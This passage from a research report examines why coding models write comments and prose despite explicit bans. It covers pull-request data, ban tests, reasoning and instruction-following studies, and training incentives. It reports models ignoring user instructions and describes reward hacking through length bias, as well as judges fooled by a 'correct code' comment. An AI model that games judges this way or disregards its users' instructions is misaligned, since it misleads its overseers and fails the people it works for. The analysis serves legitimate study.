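Field data fill part of that gap. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares pull requests (proposed changes to a project) by five coding agents and by humans. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025 and come from public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. Kraishan measured code quality in the added lines of Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, about 1.35 million lines across 8,933 pull requests. The comment ratio is the share of these added lines that are comments, so comments already in the files don't count.

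| Author | Pull requests analyzed | Median changed lines, all pull requests | Median comment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 241 | 495 | 0.076 |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,102 | 76 | 0.065 |
| Cursor | 571 | 96 | 0.042 |
| OpenAI Codex | 4,570 | 63 | 0 |
| Devin | 1,224 | 61 | 0 |
| Human | 1,225 | 52 | 0 |

The median share of added lines that were comments was zero for human programmers, Codex and Devin, an agent from the company Cognition, meaning that at least half of the pull requests in each group added no comment lines. For Claude Code, the median was 7.6%. Of the four measures of code structure that Kraishan compared, the comment ratio separated the groups most clearly.

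Size accounts for only some of this. A change of 50 lines can contain no comment where a change of 500 lines would contain several, and Claude Code's pull requests were by far the largest. But Copilot's median change was only slightly larger than Devin's, and the two agents still differed. Kraishan also points out that users chose different tasks for each agent.

These are commenting habits, not known violations, because nobody knows what instructions the agents had. Some projects may have had context files that asked for comments. Developers may also have deleted comments before opening the pull request, so an agent may have written more comments than were counted. Claude Code's old rule against comments may already have been in force when it produced its ratio of 0.076, but Anthropic doesn't date the rule precisely enough to tell.

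The ratios are much lower than most of the comment shares on LiveCodeBench, but the two aren't directly comparable because one counts lines and the other tokens. The agents were also mostly adding to existing projects instead of writing whole programs.

### A ban on comments in a controlled test

Pan and colleagues tested a ban on code comments with 14 models and 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. The ban began with "Output only the final code" and named every kind of comment, so it left little room for interpretation.

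The ban had a large effect. Averaged over the 14 models, the mean comment share fell from 22.7% to 6.3%, and for 12 of them it ended up below 10%. The results for seven of the models show how much they differed:

| Model | No ban | With ban | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 39.5% | 0.1% | over 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.6% | 0.1% | over 99% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.7% | 1.4% | 91% |
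| GPT-5.4-Nano | 39.4% | 9.4% | 76% |
| CodeGeeX4-9B | 11.8% | 7.1% | 40% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 36.3% | 24.6% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 37.7% | 26.6% | 29% |

Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had one of the highest comment shares without the ban and almost no comments with it, so a model that comments heavily by default can still comply. Qwen3-235B-A22B had about the same share without the ban but kept most of its comments under it. Qwen3-235B-A22B and MiMo-V2-Flash together account for more than half of the average comment share under the ban, which would be about 3% without them.

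The 10% threshold makes models that already comment little look more compliant than they are. CodeGeeX4-9B is below it at 7.1%, but the ban cut its comment share by only 40%. Qwen3-8B is also below it, but its share fell by only about half, from 12.5% to 6.4%.

Qwen3-235B-A22B's programs averaged 26.6% comments under the ban. No program can be more than 100% comments, so at least 26.6% of the programs, or 281 of 1,055, broke the ban. The true number must be higher, because programs normally contain code as well. If the programs that broke the ban had the model's usual share of comments, about 71% of its programs broke it. The same calculation gives about 68% for MiMo-V2-Flash and 24% for GPT-5.4-Nano. These three percentages are rough illustrations, since a model under a ban may write shorter comments instead of commenting fewer programs.

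The figure at the other end of the table, 0.1% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, is just as uncertain in relative terms. It could come from three programs with the usual amount of comments, or from a comment of two or three tokens in roughly one program in ten.

Lack of ability doesn't explain the two worst results. Without the ban, Qwen3-235B-A22B solved nearly as many problems as DeepSeek-V3.2, which complied almost completely. The two models also responded to the system prompt. Under a policy requiring detailed comments, their comment shares rose to 64.1% and 66.7%. Both instructions changed how much they commented, but the ban had much less effect.

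The share of comments in a program can also fall because the program gets longer, even if the amount of comment text stays the same. Under the ban, MiMo-V2-Flash's average program grew from 1,119 to 1,628 tokens, which Pan and colleagues attribute to long outputs that failed to stop. Its comment text may therefore have shrunk very little, though the exact amount can't be calculated from the averages.

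A milder instruction, which allowed short comments but asked for no more than one per logical block, worked less well, lowering the average comment share only to 14.9%. The share rose for two models, from 11.3% to 12.9% for Llama-4-Maverick and from 11.8% to 14.7% for CodeGeeX4-9B. Both may still have followed the instruction, because they commented so little by default that one comment per block could have been more than they would otherwise have written.

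### How far the ban test reaches

Each problem in the test was a single request with the ban in the system prompt, while user reports often involve an agent that has been working in a large project for some time. The test programs were also single Python files, so the results may not carry over to an agent that edits existing code in TypeScript or Swift. The ban also made some models solve fewer problems.

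The tested models also don't closely match the ones users complained about. The test included no Claude model and no large Gemini model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 only to write comments that they then gave to weaker models.) Several of the 14 tested models are small or inexpensive versions, such as GPT-5.4-Nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and most of the largest models of 2026 are missing. The near-perfect result for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite doesn't refute the Google AI Studio user's complaint, because that user had a different task and may have used a different Gemini model.

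The results also don't separate models that wrote a chain of thought from those that answered directly. They therefore show that current models vary greatly in how well they obey a plain ban on comments, but not whether reasoning plays a part.

### Tests of "return only code"

No published controlled test appears to have measured how much prose models add when told to return only code. The closest is a small trial by Liang (2025), in *Why Gemini 2.5 Pro Won't Stop Talking (And How to Fix It)*, on the website of an evaluation tool. By default, Gemini 2.5 Pro added excessive comments and repeated unchanged code. The instruction "Minimize prose" made little difference. But that instruction allows some prose, so an answer with an introduction and a summary doesn't clearly violate it.

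Pan and colleagues have released their generated outputs, which may be enough for a proper test. Four of the nine policies they tried told the model to output only code. One was the ban on comments, and the other three asked for comments inside the program but no text outside it. With 14 models and 1,055 problems, these four policies produced about 59,000 outputs, and each model was also run without any such policy for comparison. Pan and colleagues didn't count surrounding prose, but if the released files contain the complete answers, a short script could count how many have text outside the code. The three policies that asked for comments would be especially useful because they would show whether a model still adds text outside the program when it can explain the code inside it.

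## Does reasoning make models follow instructions less well?

There are two main reasons to suspect that a chain of thought makes a model worse at obeying a ban on comments. The first is that it puts more text between the instruction and the code. A model that answers directly starts the code a few hundred tokens after the words "no comments", while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens in between. The second is that this text has little to do with the form of the answer. A chain of thought about Two-Sum, for example, is mostly about lookups, duplicates and running time.

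Reasoning could also help models follow instructions. A model that ends its chain of thought with "the user wants no comments" has restated the rule just before writing the code. Most experiments on this question test general constraints, such as word limits and bans on commas, rather than bans on code comments.

### Asking a model to think first

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on IFEval and ComplexBench, with and without a prompt to reason step by step before answering. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions whose constraints often depend on one another. Every model ran at temperature 0.

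With the prompt, compliance on IFEval fell for every model except Mixtral 8x7B, which improved from 53.0% to 56.4%. Llama 3 8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5% to 79.5%. On ComplexBench, all the models did worse, though DeepSeek-V3 lost only 0.1 points.

Most of these were ordinary chat models responding to a prompt, not reasoning models. When Li and colleagues compared two models that have built-in reasoning with their counterparts that don't, the differences were much smaller:

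| Model | IFEval | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 69.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 90.2% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 83.3% | 71.1% |

IFEval has roughly 800 constraints, so Claude's loss of 0.4 points amounts to about three of them. The two DeepSeek models also had different training, so the chain of thought may not explain the gap between them.

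Li and colleagues used the loose IFEval score, which can hide unwanted greetings and closing remarks.

They also read through all 541 IFEval cases and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench to see how reasoning had helped or hurt. It helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on the content and missed a simple rule, like a word limit or a ban on capital letters. It also hurt when the model added something seemingly helpful that broke a rule, such as commentary after a response that should have contained only a quotation. This is very similar to adding a summary below code that should have stood alone.

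### What the attention data show

Li and colleagues looked for a mechanism in the models' attention. When a language model computes the next token, it gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes, and these weights add up to 1. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out the words in each prompt that stated a constraint. They then measured the weight on those words while the model wrote its answer:

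```text
constraint attention = average weight on the constraint tokens,
                       averaged over all tokens of the answer

attention drop       = constraint attention without reasoning
                       - constraint attention with reasoning
```

In most cases, the constraint got less weight after a chain of thought. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, this drop was larger on average when reasoning had made compliance worse, especially in the early and middle layers.

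Some of this drop occurs simply because reasoning adds tokens. If a model spread its attention evenly over 300 tokens, each would get a weight of 1/300. After 1,200 tokens of reasoning, each would get 1/1,500, even if the rule still affected the output as much as before. A drop is therefore weak evidence that the rule is influencing the model less. The difference in the size of the drop between the cases that got worse and the rest is better evidence, but it is still a correlation. A prompt with demanding content could both draw attention away from the rule and make the rule harder to follow.

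Li and colleagues also found no meaningful relationship between the length of the reasoning and compliance, which is awkward for the distance explanation.

### Longer chains of thought

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about length in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. Each of the 420 prompts in their benchmark, MathIF, combines a mathematics problem, from primary school to competition level, with one to three constraints that a script can check, such as "no commas" or a fixed closing phrase. Of the 23 reasoning models they tested, the best, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints on only 50.7% of the prompts.

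That low score doesn't show that reasoning caused it, because Qwen2.5-7B, the starting point for Fu and colleagues' own training runs, met all the constraints in just 16.0% of the prompts before any reasoning training. The evidence about length comes from three other results.

For three of the models, Fu and colleagues sorted the outputs into six groups by the length of the chain of thought. Compliance fell as the length increased. But harder problems usually need longer reasoning, and on average the models complied most on the easiest of the five problem sets and much less on the hardest. The length of the reasoning may therefore only indicate how hard the problem was.

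They then lengthened the reasoning artificially by adding the word "Wait" each time DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B would have ended its chain of thought. As they increased the number of these extensions from two to eight, the share of constraints the model met declined steadily. The problems were the same each time, so difficulty can't explain the decline. However, this result comes from one small model, and forcing it to continue past the point where it would have answered may have made its output worse in general.

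Finally, they trained the same model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that reach the correct result. They varied the maximum length of a response during training, and overlong responses earned no reward:

| Maximum length in training | Met all constraints | Single constraints met | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1% | 36.6% | 36.1% |
| 1k tokens | 19.1% | 39.9% | 28.7% |
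| 2k tokens | 16.4% | 36.8% | 36.3% |
| 4k tokens | 16.9% | 35.9% | 40.0% |
| 8k tokens | 14.3% | 34.1% | 39.8% |

Fu and colleagues describe a consistent decline in compliance as the limit rises, but the share of prompts with all constraints met goes up slightly between 2k and 4k. The gap between 1k and 8k is 20 prompts out of 420, which is about as large as chance could easily produce. The decline is probably real, since it also appears for single constraints, but it's small.

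Repeating the constraint at the end of the chain of thought also improved compliance, as the distance explanation predicts. However, stating a rule twice might help at any distance.

The conflict with Li and colleagues' findings may come from a difference in tasks. IFEval consists mostly of short writing tasks, where long reasoning is less of a sign that the problem is hard. If the length of reasoning itself affected how well models follow instructions, it should do so on IFEval too.

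### The effect of training for reasoning

The training that teaches a model to reason could weaken its instruction following even when it reasons only briefly. Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models on mathematics in several ways. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B met all the constraints in 16.0% of prompts. That fell to 7.9% after it learned to imitate long chains of thought, and to 10.5% after reinforcement learning alone. The other three models started at about 10% and lost roughly two points at most. A small extra reward for using the markers that separate reasoning from the answer raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to 14.5%.

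The training in these runs rewarded correct mathematics and, at most, the right markers. Commercial developers also train models to follow instructions, and the benefit can carry over to answers that involve reasoning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes an 8B model that can answer with or without a chain of thought. Its developers rewarded it for following instructions only when it answered directly, yet it also became substantially better at following them when it used a chain of thought, reaching 85.3% on IFEval. They suspect that giving the same training with the chain of thought on would have taught the model to write poor answers that still passed the checking script.

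### Switching reasoning on and off in one model

The cleanest test compares a single model with thinking on and off, because the training is then identical. Senthil Kumar (2026) ran this test on five Qwen3 models and four Hunyuan models from Tencent in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*. Each model answered the 541 IFEval prompts in both modes, always choosing the most probable token. The strict scores below cover only the final answer. "Fixed" prompts passed only with thinking on, and "broken" prompts passed only with thinking off.

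| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0% | 70.6% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.1% | 73.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.1% | 49.7% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.4% | 64.7% | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.4% | 63.4% | 11.8% | 11.6% |
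| Hunyuan-A13B | 71.0% | 72.5% | 10.4% | 8.5% |

Thinking made every Qwen3 model slightly worse and three of the four Hunyuan models slightly better. None of the nine differences would be statistically significant at the 5% level on its own. Qwen3-14B, for instance, passed about 26 prompts only with thinking and about 29 only without it. The consistent direction within each family suggests that the effect is real but depends on the family.

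Between 10% and 24% of the prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Some of these changes may have little to do with reasoning, because even a harmless change to the input can alter a model's output.

Senthil Kumar also found a clearer pattern when comparing types of constraint. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models scored an average of 5.3 points higher on constraints that require planning across the whole answer, such as counting or coordinating its parts. They scored an average of 8.5 points lower on constraints that require exact form, where one wrong token or punctuation mark is enough to fail.

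Senthil Kumar defined these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split in those models partly reflects how the groups were chosen. The Hunyuan results are a fairer check because the groups stayed the same. In the Hunyuan models, planning constraints gained 10.6 to 20.1 points, and exact-form constraints lost 5.3 to 9.6. A ban on comments looks more like an exact-form constraint, since a single comment breaks it. If it behaves like one, thinking could make violations more common even in a model whose overall score improves. But IFEval has no ban on code comments, so this is an extrapolation.

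### Longer answers and rules the model has noticed

Part of the loss on exact-form constraints comes from longer final answers. In the Qwen3 models, thinking barely changed the typical answer's length, but it made a minority of answers much longer, which raised the average by 11 to 67 words. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss on these constraints shrank from 8.5 points to about two.

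Comparing only pairs of answers with similar length makes sense for a ban on commas, because a longer answer has more places for a comma. It would be misleading for a ban on comments or surrounding prose, because the forbidden text can itself make the answer longer, and the comparison would then exclude many of the violations.

Senthil Kumar also checked whether the chain of thought addressed the rule, using a small model trained for search to score how relevant each part of the reasoning was to it. The most relevant part fell in the first third of the chain of thought in about half the cases, so models often consider the rule early and then move on. The distance between that early reasoning and the final answer could therefore affect whether they follow the rule.

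But the relevance of the reasoning to the rule hardly predicted compliance. The correlation was about 0.02 for planning constraints and −0.05 for exact-form ones, and the planning cases that failed only with thinking on had the highest average relevance. If the relevance scores are sound, many of these failures happen after the model has considered the rule, so simple forgetting doesn't explain them. The length of the chain of thought was also a poor predictor. Longer reasoning went with slightly worse compliance on planning constraints (a correlation of −0.10) and slightly better compliance on exact-form ones (+0.18). The exact-form result is the opposite of what we would expect for a ban on comments if compliance simply fell as more text separated the rule from the answer.

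Results for newer models are also mixed. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as recognizing palindromes. Qwen3.6-27B did worse on the palindrome task with thinking on, while Gemma4-31B performed almost the same with thinking on or off. These tasks require the same kind of precision as exact-form constraints, but they don't test whether a model obeys an instruction to leave something out.

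### Rules about the reasoning itself

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower compliance, but for instructions that apply to the chain of thought, such as "When reasoning, refrain from the use of any commas." It tests six open reasoning models on 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense, paired with six kinds of rule.

On average, only 15.6% of the chains of thought followed the rule. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, reached 25.0%. No model ever wrote its reasoning entirely in capital letters or as JSON when the rule required it. When Kwon and colleagues applied the same rules to text in the main response, average compliance was 57.3%, and the best model reached 78.7%.

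A ban on comments covers only the final answer, so the 15.6% doesn't measure how often models break such a ban. For the 57.3%, Kwon and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning between tags in the main response and applied the rules to that reasoning. The models had to explain themselves at length while following the rules, so the 57.3% isn't an ordinary compliance rate for final answers either.

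The gap between the two scores shows that a model can treat the two parts of its output very differently. Kwon and colleagues suggest that this comes from training, because reinforcement learning rewards correct results and puts little weight on how the reasoning is written. A chain of thought full of comments therefore does not reliably predict comments in the code.

They also found that models broke the rules more often on harder question sets, with an average correlation of 0.78 between accuracy and compliance. The pattern held after they adjusted for reasoning length, which again suggests that difficulty matters separately from distance. But each correlation is based on only five question sets.

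### Unnecessary reasoning

Reasoning models also sometimes write far more than a task needs. *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 prompts that are easy for people but designed to set off needless reasoning. It compares reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o, which answers directly. The reasoning models generated up to 70 times more tokens than necessary and often failed where simpler models succeeded.

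This isn't evidence that reasoning models are too talkative to leave out comments. The figure of 70 is a maximum, on prompts chosen to provoke the problem. A reasoning model can also spend most of its tokens on the chain of thought, so a high total doesn't mean that the user received a long answer. Besides instruction following, Bamgbose and colleagues tested whether models avoid inventing facts, ignore redundant information and recognize questions that have no answer.

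### Comment share with more and less reasoning

If reasoning generally made models more likely to explain their code, the same model should comment more when it reasons more. Pan and colleagues' data on default comment shares allow a rough check because they include several models with and without thinking, or at different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons.

| Model | Setting | Problems solved | Comment share |
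|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | No thinking | 62.4% | 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Thinking | 70.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thinking | 59.4% | 24.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Thinking | 68.5% | 15.9% |
| o1 | Low effort | 75.9% | 58.5% |
| o1 | Medium effort | 78.3% | 56.8% |
| o1 | High effort | 83.2% | 50.1% |
| o3-mini | Low effort | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| o3-mini | Medium effort | 75.4% | 46.1% |
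| o3-mini | High effort | 77.7% | 45.4% |
| o4-mini | Low effort | 77.4% | 29.9% |
| o4-mini | Medium effort | 84.5% | 28.9% |
| o4-mini | High effort | 87.3% | 28.2% |
| Kimi-k1.6 | Standard | 80.2% | 7.7% |
| Kimi-k1.6 | High effort | 86.0% | 10.7% |

Both Claude models and o1 wrote fewer comments when they reasoned more, while o3-mini and o4-mini barely changed. Only Kimi-k1.6 showed the expected increase in comments, of three points. All six models solved more problems at the higher settings, so the extra reasoning did have an effect.

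One possible reason is that, after working out its plan in the chain of thought, a model has less to explain in the code. Another is that the programs became longer, which would also lower the share.

Among separately trained models, the reasoning version sometimes has a higher comment share and sometimes a lower one. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash had a comment share of 1.3%, while two dated releases of its Thinking version had about 30%. A third entry for the Thinking version had only 3.0%, which weakens the evidence that reasoning greatly increases comments. In the DeepSeek family, V3 had 31.0% and the May 2025 version of the reasoning model R1 had 0.1%. Differences in training evidently affect how much a model comments far more than turning thinking on or off does in the two Claude models.

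These all describe default behavior, so a model could comment less when it reasons and still be worse at obeying a ban on comments. The leaderboard submissions may also have differed in other settings.

GPT-OSS-120B, one of the six reasoning models that Kwon and colleagues tested, reduced its comment share to 1.4% in the ban test, so a reasoning model can largely comply. However, Pan and colleagues limited each output in that test to 4,096 tokens, which leaves little room for the very long chains of thought that the distance explanation concerns.

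None of these experiments gave one model the same coding problems and the same ban on comments with thinking on and off, then counted the programs that contained comments. This would be easy to run because the Qwen3 and Hunyuan models are openly available and can switch modes. The effect of thinking is probably smaller than the differences between models, unless reasoning affects bans on comments much more than it affects other instructions. Turning thinking on changed the share of IFEval prompts passed by at most 3.5 percentage points. In contrast, Qwen3-235B-A22B's code was still more than a quarter comments under a ban that DeepSeek-V3.2 followed almost perfectly.

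## Does training reward comments and explanations?

Models differ in how much they comment by far more than reasoning can account for, and training is the most likely reason.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In instruction tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Preference training raises the probability of answers that people or other models rate highly, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks does the same for answers that pass, such as code that passes its tests. Any of these stages could teach a model to comment by default. But that would explain comments written despite instructions only if the stage also made the habit stronger than the instruction, and there is much less evidence for this.

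### Comments in the pretraining data

A common guess is that models comment so much because they learned from tutorials and programming sites, where most code comes with an explanation. This is hard to test because the large developers rarely publish how much tutorial text they use. The guess also explains the prose around code better than it explains comments, since much of the explanation in tutorials is in paragraphs outside the code.

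*Code Needs Comments* (Song, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives better figures for comments in source files, measured in the data used to train StarCoder, an open coding model. Across ten programming languages, comments averaged 16.7% of the characters, not counting spaces and line breaks. Python had the most, at 21.9%, and PHP and TypeScript the least, at 12.1%. Removing the comments from the Python data shrank it from 20.8 to 16.7 billion tokens, so comments made up about 20% of its tokens. This figure is easier to compare with Pan and colleagues' comment shares.

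A model that commented as often as this pretraining data would have a comment share of about 20% in Python. Many models are near that figure, but others are at 0.1% or 71.4%, so pretraining can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is rough, because commercial developers use other data and competition programs differ from ordinary source files.

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 provide a better test because DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model. The comment share was 31.0% for V3, 8.4% for an early R1 tested by Pan and colleagues, and 0.1% for the May 2025 version of R1. Unless the leaderboard runs used very different settings, these differences come from training after pretraining.

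Developers also have a reason to keep comments in training data, or add more. Song and colleagues thought existing code had too few. They had GPT-4 comment several thousand files, trained a smaller model on the 4,394 best examples, and used it to comment a large collection of Python code. In the files they kept, the proportion of comments rose from 23.1% to 38.2%. Models trained further on these files did better on two standard sets of programming problems. Those scores measure whether programs work, so they don't show whether the models wrote more comments.

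*On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) gives another reason to train on commented code. Models trained this way fixed about two to three times as many bugs when the code they had to repair had comments, and did only slightly worse when it didn't. A developer who wants a model to understand commented code would therefore keep comments in the training data, even if that also makes the model more likely to write them.

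Training on commented source files plausibly leads models to comment by default. It may also lead some models to comment when told not to, but this is conjecture, since models that obey a ban almost perfectly, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, presumably learned from similar files.

### Example answers

In instruction tuning, developers choose the answers that the model imitates, so they can favor comments directly. For example, according to *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the Qwen team used a checklist to assess instruction-tuning examples for its coding models, and one item was whether the code had comments.

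The resulting models don't comment much. Pan and colleagues' data include two of them and the general Qwen2.5 models of the same size:

| Size | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| 32B | 6.7% | 9.4% |

The coding models' comment share is about three percentage points higher, which could come from the checklist, the additional code in pretraining or something else. It is still less than half the comment share of the Python files in StarCoder's data.

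Imitating another model's answers may have a stronger effect. Nvidia made OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B by training a Qwen2.5 model on answers from the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. Both Nemotron and that version of R1 have a comment share of 0.1%, compared with 6.7% for the standard Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Nemotron seems to have learned to leave out comments from R1's answers. Training on answers from a model that comments heavily would presumably lead to more comments. This is only one case, but it suggests that a model's default level of commenting could plausibly come from imitation, without any explicit reward for comments.

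### How a small preference becomes a habit

In preference training, people usually compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer then trains a reward model to give each answer a score, *r*, that predicts these choices. The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

```text
P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))
```

If both answers have the same score, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

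Suppose two answers to Two-Sum both work, but only one has comments, and people choose the commented one 60% of the time. The reward model will learn to score it higher by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. The score is a single number, so it doesn't record whether the extra 0.41 came from clarity, apparent effort or length.

The developer then trains the language model to get high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of this training is:

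```text
odds of a commented answer after training
    = odds before training × exp(score gap / β)
```

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A model that comments in 20% of its answers has odds of 0.25. With a score gap of 0.41, training changes that as follows:

| Penalty strength (β) | Answers with comments after training |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 27% |
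| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

With a weak penalty, a 60% preference for comments makes the model comment in 94% of its answers. Real training only approximates this ideal, and real answers differ in more than their comments. But the calculation shows why a model may comment far more consistently than its raters would have wanted.

This explains why models add comments by default. If the prompt forbids comments, careful raters should choose the answer without them, and the reward model can learn to do the same if its training data includes enough of these comparisons. Otherwise, it may keep giving the commented answer a higher score. Whether this happens in commercial reward models is conjecture. A researcher could test prompts that forbid comments on versions of an open model from before and after preference training, such as those the Allen Institute for AI publishes for OLMo.

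### Length bias in reward models

Many studies have found that reward models give higher scores to longer answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task better). It also describes length bias in reward models that score each step of a chain of thought.

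*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between the length of 4,000 outputs and their scores from a reward model trained on ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) studies the same problem, which also occurs in a method that trains the language model directly on comparisons between outputs, without a separate reward model.

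Developers also use language models in place of human raters, which can make the bias toward longer answers worse. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did.

Some of this preference is reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often rate thorough explanations above short, vague ones, and that some users ask for detail. A correlation between length and score is therefore an error only when the extra text adds nothing or the user has asked for less.

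More recent results show that reward models can also favor short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and measured how often they scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. The verbose solutions came from a prompt asking for a rewrite at least two to three times as long with the same answer.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the correct solution was concise | Accuracy when it was verbose |
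|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

Only DeBERTa, which is based on a much older model, did better when the correct solution was verbose. The other four did 7.5 to 25 points worse. If a developer trained a coding model with one of these four and the pattern carried over to code, the model might learn to explain less.

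Researchers have shown that length bias exists, but its direction depends on the reward model. None of these results concerns comments in code. Length bias is a plausible cause of both comments and surrounding prose, and probably a stronger cause of prose, which can be any length without affecting the program.

### Comments that influence code judges

A developer can also use a language model's verdicts on code as rewards. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether comments affect such verdicts. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 programming contest problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They removed the original comments, inserted new ones and asked six models whether each program was correct.

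The simplest insertion was the comment "correct code" at the top of the program. It had a large effect on the verdicts for Python:

| Judge | Correct programs accepted | With the comment | Wrong programs accepted | With the comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 92.2% | 36.9% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 88.1% | 36.5% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 82.8% | 19.3% | 34.7% |
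| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% | 83.3% | 16.5% | 41.9% |

A model trained on these verdicts could earn more reward by adding a comment that praises its own code. But when the comments described a different task from the one the program performed, GPT-4o accepted only 60.5% of the correct Python programs, down from 84.7%. A comment presenting the programmer as a beginner lowered the figure to 79.6%, and one presenting the programmer as an expert left it almost unchanged. The judges were responding to what the comments said rather than favoring commented code in general.

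Length did have some effect of its own. Moon and colleagues added working but unused functions to the programs. Adding one function had no consistent effect on the six judges. With eight, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 89.3% of correct Python programs, up from 79.7%, and 53.4% of wrong ones, up from 36.5%. The extra functions also made the programs look more complex, so length may not be the only reason.

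Telling Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict reduced the effect of "correct code", but the share of wrong programs it accepted still rose by 6.7 points, compared with 11.7 points without that instruction.

These judges are now old, and few models write "correct code" above their programs unprompted. Moon and colleagues didn't test ordinary comments that accurately describe the next line. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes a setup closer to the comments users complain about, in which two answers contain identical code but one also has a long note justifying the answer. A judge may mistake the longer explanation for more rigorous work.

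Moon and colleagues have shown that comments can change a judge's verdict. Rewards from such judges plausibly teach some models to comment, depending on how much their developers rely on them. Tests are a more reliable reward wherever they exist.

### A reward that only runs the tests

Suppose the instruction for Two-Sum is "output only code, no comments", and the reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The plain program and the commented one both pass, so both earn 1, even though the commented one breaks the instruction.

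A developer can fix this by subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that breaks the ban:

```text
reward = (1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0)
         - (λ if the answer breaks the ban, otherwise 0)
```

| Answer | Tests only | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, passes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Commented, passes | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Plain, fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
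| Commented, fails | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −1.2 |

When both programs pass, even a very small penalty for comments gives the plain one a higher reward. A penalty above 1 is too strong, because a plain program that doesn't work then gets a higher reward than a commented one that does.

A small penalty may not be enough if something else in training favors comments. If a reward model adds 0.2 for a well-explained answer, the commented program scores 1.1 with λ = 0.1 and still ranks first, so the penalty has to be larger than the bonus. If 70% of commented programs pass but only 60% of plain ones do, λ must be above 0.1 for plain programs to score higher on average. If the checker catches only half of the violations, λ has to be twice as large.

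### Why an unpenalized habit persists or drifts

Many developers train models with GRPO or a variant of it. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes an answer more probable if its reward is above the group's average and less probable if it is below. When all the answers pass, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't make any of them more or less probable. In that case, a model that already wrote comments before this stage isn't trained to stop.

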